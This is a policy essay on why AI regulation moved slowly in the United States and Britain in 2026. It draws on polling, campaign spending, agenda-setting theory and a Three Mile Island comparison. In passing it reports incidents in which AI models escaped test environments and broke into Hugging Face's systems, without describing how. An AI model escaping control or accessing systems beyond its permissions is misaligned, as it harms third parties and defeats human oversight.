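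MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74 percent of voters want a bipartisan agency to regulate AI. Combined with the Times/Siena figure, this means roughly 150 voters want regulation for every one who votes mainly on AI. If 0.5 percent of voters decided on AI alone, and they split 80 to 20 instead of evenly in favour of the candidate who supports a law, that candidate's margin would improve by 0.3 points, which would decide almost no race. If 3 percent of voters decided this way, the margin would improve by 1.8 points, enough to matter in a close race.

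Brad Carson, who leads a network of political committees that campaign for AI safety, describes politics as "stitching together intense voters, even if they're a small fraction of the electorate". Hashim and colleagues add that gun safety and abortion have never been top-five issues for most voters but can still swing elections. Campaigns apparently thought AI could have a similar effect, since technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democrats' advertising spending. One advertisement in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning of human extinction. But voters who care about AI often don't know which party to support, unlike those who care about guns or abortion.

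### Parties, money and the choice of rule

Few Americans see either party as better on AI. Data centres were the most contested AI issue of the campaign, but even they didn't divide voters neatly by party. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most people who opposed them voted Democratic, but most Republicans also opposed having a new one nearby and still voted mainly for Republicans. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. It attributes this to candidates of both parties having turned against data centres, which made it hard for Democrats to stand out.

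Gage counts $72.3 million of election spending by AI-focused super PACs, which can raise unlimited sums. Groups that favour light regulation spent $27.9 million and groups that want stricter rules spent $44.4 million, so campaign advertising can't explain why no law passed. Access to the president may matter more. The Straits Times (*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a committee aligned with President Trump, and that Brockman was among the executives who met Trump at the White House in September 2026. That doesn't show that the money bought a policy. Some companies also ask for regulation, which critics suspect is an attempt at regulatory capture.

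Supporters of a law can also block one another. Some disagree, for example, over whether a federal law should override state laws. Suppose 70 of 100 senators want an AI law, but 30 of them reject any bill that overrides state laws, 25 reject any bill that doesn't, and 15 would accept either. A bill that overrides state laws would get 40 votes, and one that leaves them alone would get 45. Neither would reach the 60 votes that most bills need to get past a filibuster.

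### Windows and cycles

A sudden event can make up for low salience, at least briefly. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon described three processes that run largely independently. People come to see some condition as a problem. Specialists draft solutions, often years before anyone wants them. Elections and shifts in the national mood change who holds power. A new law becomes likely when someone brings all three together during a short "policy window". A sudden, widely noticed event that pushes an issue onto the political agenda, called a focusing event, can help open the window. Kingdon thought such events seldom do this alone and mostly reinforce a concern people already have.

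In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland describes how a focusing event can lead to a new law. He defines such an event as sudden, fairly rare, and harmful or suggestive of greater harm to come. It affects a particular place or group, and the public and officials learn of it at about the same time. Groups that want change then present it as proof that current policy has failed, while defenders of the policy play it down or blame one careless operator. Legislators hold hearings, and a law may follow if the groups demanding change have allies and a workable proposal.

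The break-in at Hugging Face fits only part of this definition. It was sudden and rare, and it suggested that something worse could happen. But its victim was a technology company, and most people in Engagious's August focus groups had never heard of the break-in. An event can't put much public pressure on Congress if voters don't know it happened.

In his 1972 essay *Up and Down with Ecology*, the economist Anthony Downs describes a five-stage cycle of public attention. First, experts worry about a problem that the public ignores. An event then alarms people, who are confident at first that the country can solve the problem. They gradually learn what a solution would cost and who would have to make sacrifices. Interest declines as they become discouraged or bored and another issue draws their attention. In the last stage, attention stays low, though usually higher than at the start, and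 the agencies set up during the alarm keep operating.

Downs expected this cycle for problems that most people don't experience every day. Models that break out of test environments fit that description. Data centres fit it less well, because people who blame them for high electricity prices are reminded with every bill. New AI incidents could also renew the alarm before it fades.

### Three Mile Island

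On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor's core melted. Little radiation escaped, and most later studies found no clear harm to health. The accident still frightened people, partly because *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened twelve days earlier.

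Public opinion shifted within days of the accident. The share of Americans who told Gallup that nuclear plants should cut back their operations until stricter rules were in force rose from about 40 percent in 1976 to about 66 percent in April 1979, although some of that rise may have come before the accident. The sociologists Eugene Rosa and Riley Dunlap, who reviewed three decades of polls in 1994, found that support for building new plants fell, partly recovered within months, and then declined again during the 1980s. The shock faded, as Downs would have predicted, but opinion did not return to its earlier level.

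The rules changed more slowly, though still faster than AI rules have.

| Time since the event | After Three Mile Island | After OpenAI's disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 weeks | President Carter appoints an inquiry | Two more organisations disclose incidents |
| 7 to 10 weeks | Reactors of the same make are shut for changes | AI companies sign a voluntary accord |
| 4 to 5 months | The regulator issues a list of urgent fixes | Three bills are before Congress or in draft |
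| 7 to 9 months | The inquiry reports, and utilities set up an institute to inspect one another's plants | |
| 15 to 17 months | Congress and the regulator require emergency plans | |

The nuclear response was faster mainly because the United States already had the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could order changes without a new law. The commission issued no operating licences for new reactors for almost a year. No federal agency had comparable powers over AI developers in July 2026.

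The nuclear industry's self-regulation also had a government regulator behind it. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees argued that utilities policed one another after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident because they believed another accident at any plant could ruin them all. AI companies may feel some of the same pressure, but no agency can close their laboratories if they fail to police one another.

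People credit the Three Mile Island accident with some changes that began before it. American utilities placed their last reactor order of that era in 1978, the year before the accident, after several years of cancellations. The regulator had also begun stationing inspectors at plants before the accident, and it expanded the scheme afterwards. The inquiry into the accident recommended replacing the regulator's five-member commission with a single administrator, but Congress kept the commission.

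### The American response in 2026

Washington was working on AI policy before the July break-in. ABC News reported that Trump signed an executive order in June creating a framework for the government to vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release. By mid-September, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor. Bills usually take months to draft and get through committee, so the break-in can't have prompted all of this work.

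After OpenAI's disclosure, calls for regulation came only from what the Associated Press called "some corners", including Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who leads the progressives in the House. Ten weeks later, on 29 September, Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that Trump called "morally binding". It calls for internal controls, outside evaluators and independent board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a way of making self-regulation Washington's answer to the summer's safety failures, though the accord mentions possible future "laws or regulations". Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start".

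The accord's wording is better evidence than its timing that the break-ins led to it. The companies promised to work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which closely describes what had happened in July. Timing alone can't show a link, because the companies may have had other reasons to act. The midterm elections were five weeks away, and 73 percent of Americans worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm.

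In October the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in the same month Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, backed a "kill switch" for models that "go rogue", repeating a word from the headlines. But a bill from the Republican Senate leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar was still far from a deal, and Democrats were proposing many competing ideas.

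By 4 December, members of Congress had three main proposals for frontier AI (the most capable models). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Distinctive feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
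| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Companies need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act has the clearest links to the scares. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would include Hugging Face. Its limits on capability growth resemble the slower pace Amodei had called for in September. The MONITOR Act is based more on earlier policy, since Hashim and colleagues describe its licensing scheme as a formal version of the administration's current approach.

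Only the SAFE AI Act had any Republican backers, and it had just one. Jay Obernolte, who co-led the original FRONTIER Act, had not formally joined the revised version. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to come into force, which Hashim and colleagues consider far too long given how fast AI is advancing.

### The midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. The next day, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026), the editor of the AI newsletter Transformer, judged that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. Hashim welcomes strong AI laws, so he had reason to claim a larger role for the issue.

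Other accounts gave AI a larger role in the results. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) says that opposition to data centres helped to shape key races, and The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology. Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had campaigned against data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). But Democrats with other priorities also won in the same landslide, so it is hard to attribute the victories to any one position.

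The local ballot measures are clearer evidence. Voters took the anti-data-centre side in 39 of 41 measures by Reason's count and 40 by Gage's. A ballot measure avoids most of the obstacles that hold up a bill in Congress, because the rule is already written and voters can decide that one question without giving up their preferred party. But these votes had little to do with models escaping control. Reason reports that voters' main concern about data centres was the price of electricity.

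The midterms may greatly affect AI law, even though AI probably had much less effect on the result. If Democrats ended up with the 56 Senate seats that Hashim thought possible, they would need only four Republicans to reach 60 votes. He expected a bill with mandatory testing and tough standards to pass early in 2027, though Trump would still have to sign it. In Kingdon's terms, a change in politics opened a policy window, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. The technology journalist Casey Newton put high prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption ahead of AI, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026).

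Newton also gave a reason to doubt Hashim's forecast. After 2016 many politicians were alarmed about social media, but Congress never passed meaningful regulation, and most of the regulating fell to judges and juries. The parallel isn't exact, because legislators now have detailed AI bills to debate, but it does show that several years of alarm can pass without a law.

### Britain chooses an agreement first

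On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In the announcement from the Prime Minister's Office, he warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction. Britain would use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of incidents and independent checks. Burnham would also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

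*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, published by Business Quarter in December 2026, reports that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a dedicated AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had requested in September. Both governments responded to the year's alarm with commitments rather than statutes. A British government with a majority in the Commons can pass a bill much more easily than an American president can, so gridlock is a poor explanation for Burnham's choice. The leading developers are mostly American, and a British law would have limited reach over what they build in the United States.

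### What policymakers think

Politicians' own views of AI can change quickly. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. The share who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 percent. If these were simple random samples, the margin of error on that 18-point rise would be about 6 points, so chance alone would be very unlikely to explain it.

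Support for regulation rose most among Republican officials, from 43 to 68 percent, while among Democrats it rose from 75 to 84 percent. The share of all officials who expected AI's long-term effects to be negative grew from 35 to 55 percent. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and the second took place around the time of the extinction warnings of May 2023, so the results can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of the warnings.

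Democratic and Republican officials had similar expectations of most risks and benefits but differed more over policy, so convincing a Republican official that AI is dangerous may not be enough to win support for a particular rule. Lack of knowledge could also slow lawmaking, since 52 percent of officials felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI and only 30 percent felt adequately informed. These officials don't write federal law, though Hatz and colleagues note that guidelines from the city of Seattle influenced Washington state's law.

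In *Who, why, and when to regulate AI?*, Kulani Abendroth-Dias of the Geneva Graduate Institute interviewed 65 AI experts and officials in the European Union and the United States. She then tested which risks change people's minds by randomly assigning 1,310 people to read about disinformation, job losses or children's safety online. Reading about disinformation or children's safety influenced conservatives' attitudes to regulation more than liberals'. Liberals already supported regulation more, so their support may have had less room to grow.

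This result suggests that a campaigner who needs Republican votes should talk about children before jobs. It is weaker evidence about safety scares, because none of the three texts described a model escaping control or a threat to human survival. The experiment also mixed policymakers, lobbyists and academics with the general public, and legislators may react differently from voters because they hear from lobbyists every week and have to defend their votes.

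### Are laws written in alarm bad laws?

Critics of hasty legislation often cite Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act of 1991. After several savage attacks, the House of Commons passed the bill in one day. Legislators responded to the breeds in the news rather than to the causes of dog bites, and banned certain types of dog. These types proved hard to identify, and hospital admissions for dog bites rose over the following decades.

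An AI law written in late July 2026 could have gone wrong in the same way. Lawmakers would have relied on OpenAI's first statement, which was corrected in late August, and might have trusted companies' internal monitoring too much. They also would not have known about Anthropic's incidents, which were disclosed days later, had a different cause and need a different remedy.

A common argument is that legislators seldom act without a shock. Congress began considering a bill to strengthen American food and drug law in 1933 but passed it only in 1938, after a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide had killed more than 100 people. Congress also argued about liability for oil spills for well over a decade before the Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, and passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year.

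Public alarm isn't always necessary for regulation, so the reply goes too far if it means otherwise. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT was released. But the two American cases show that a law passed after a disaster needn't be hasty. In those cases, alarm produced the votes to pass ideas that legislators had debated for years, whereas the dogs law was written and passed within weeks.

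By that standard, the AI bills of December 2026 fall in between. Researchers and officials had been discussing licensing, audits and outside testing since well before July, but limits on the pace of AI development were new to federal legislation. Congress could pass the familiar parts soon and let a regulator work out the newer ones, much as the nuclear regulator spent more than a year turning the lessons of Three Mile Island into rules. The risk, as Downs identified, is that public interest will fade before the regulator finishes, and only the companies will still be paying close attention.
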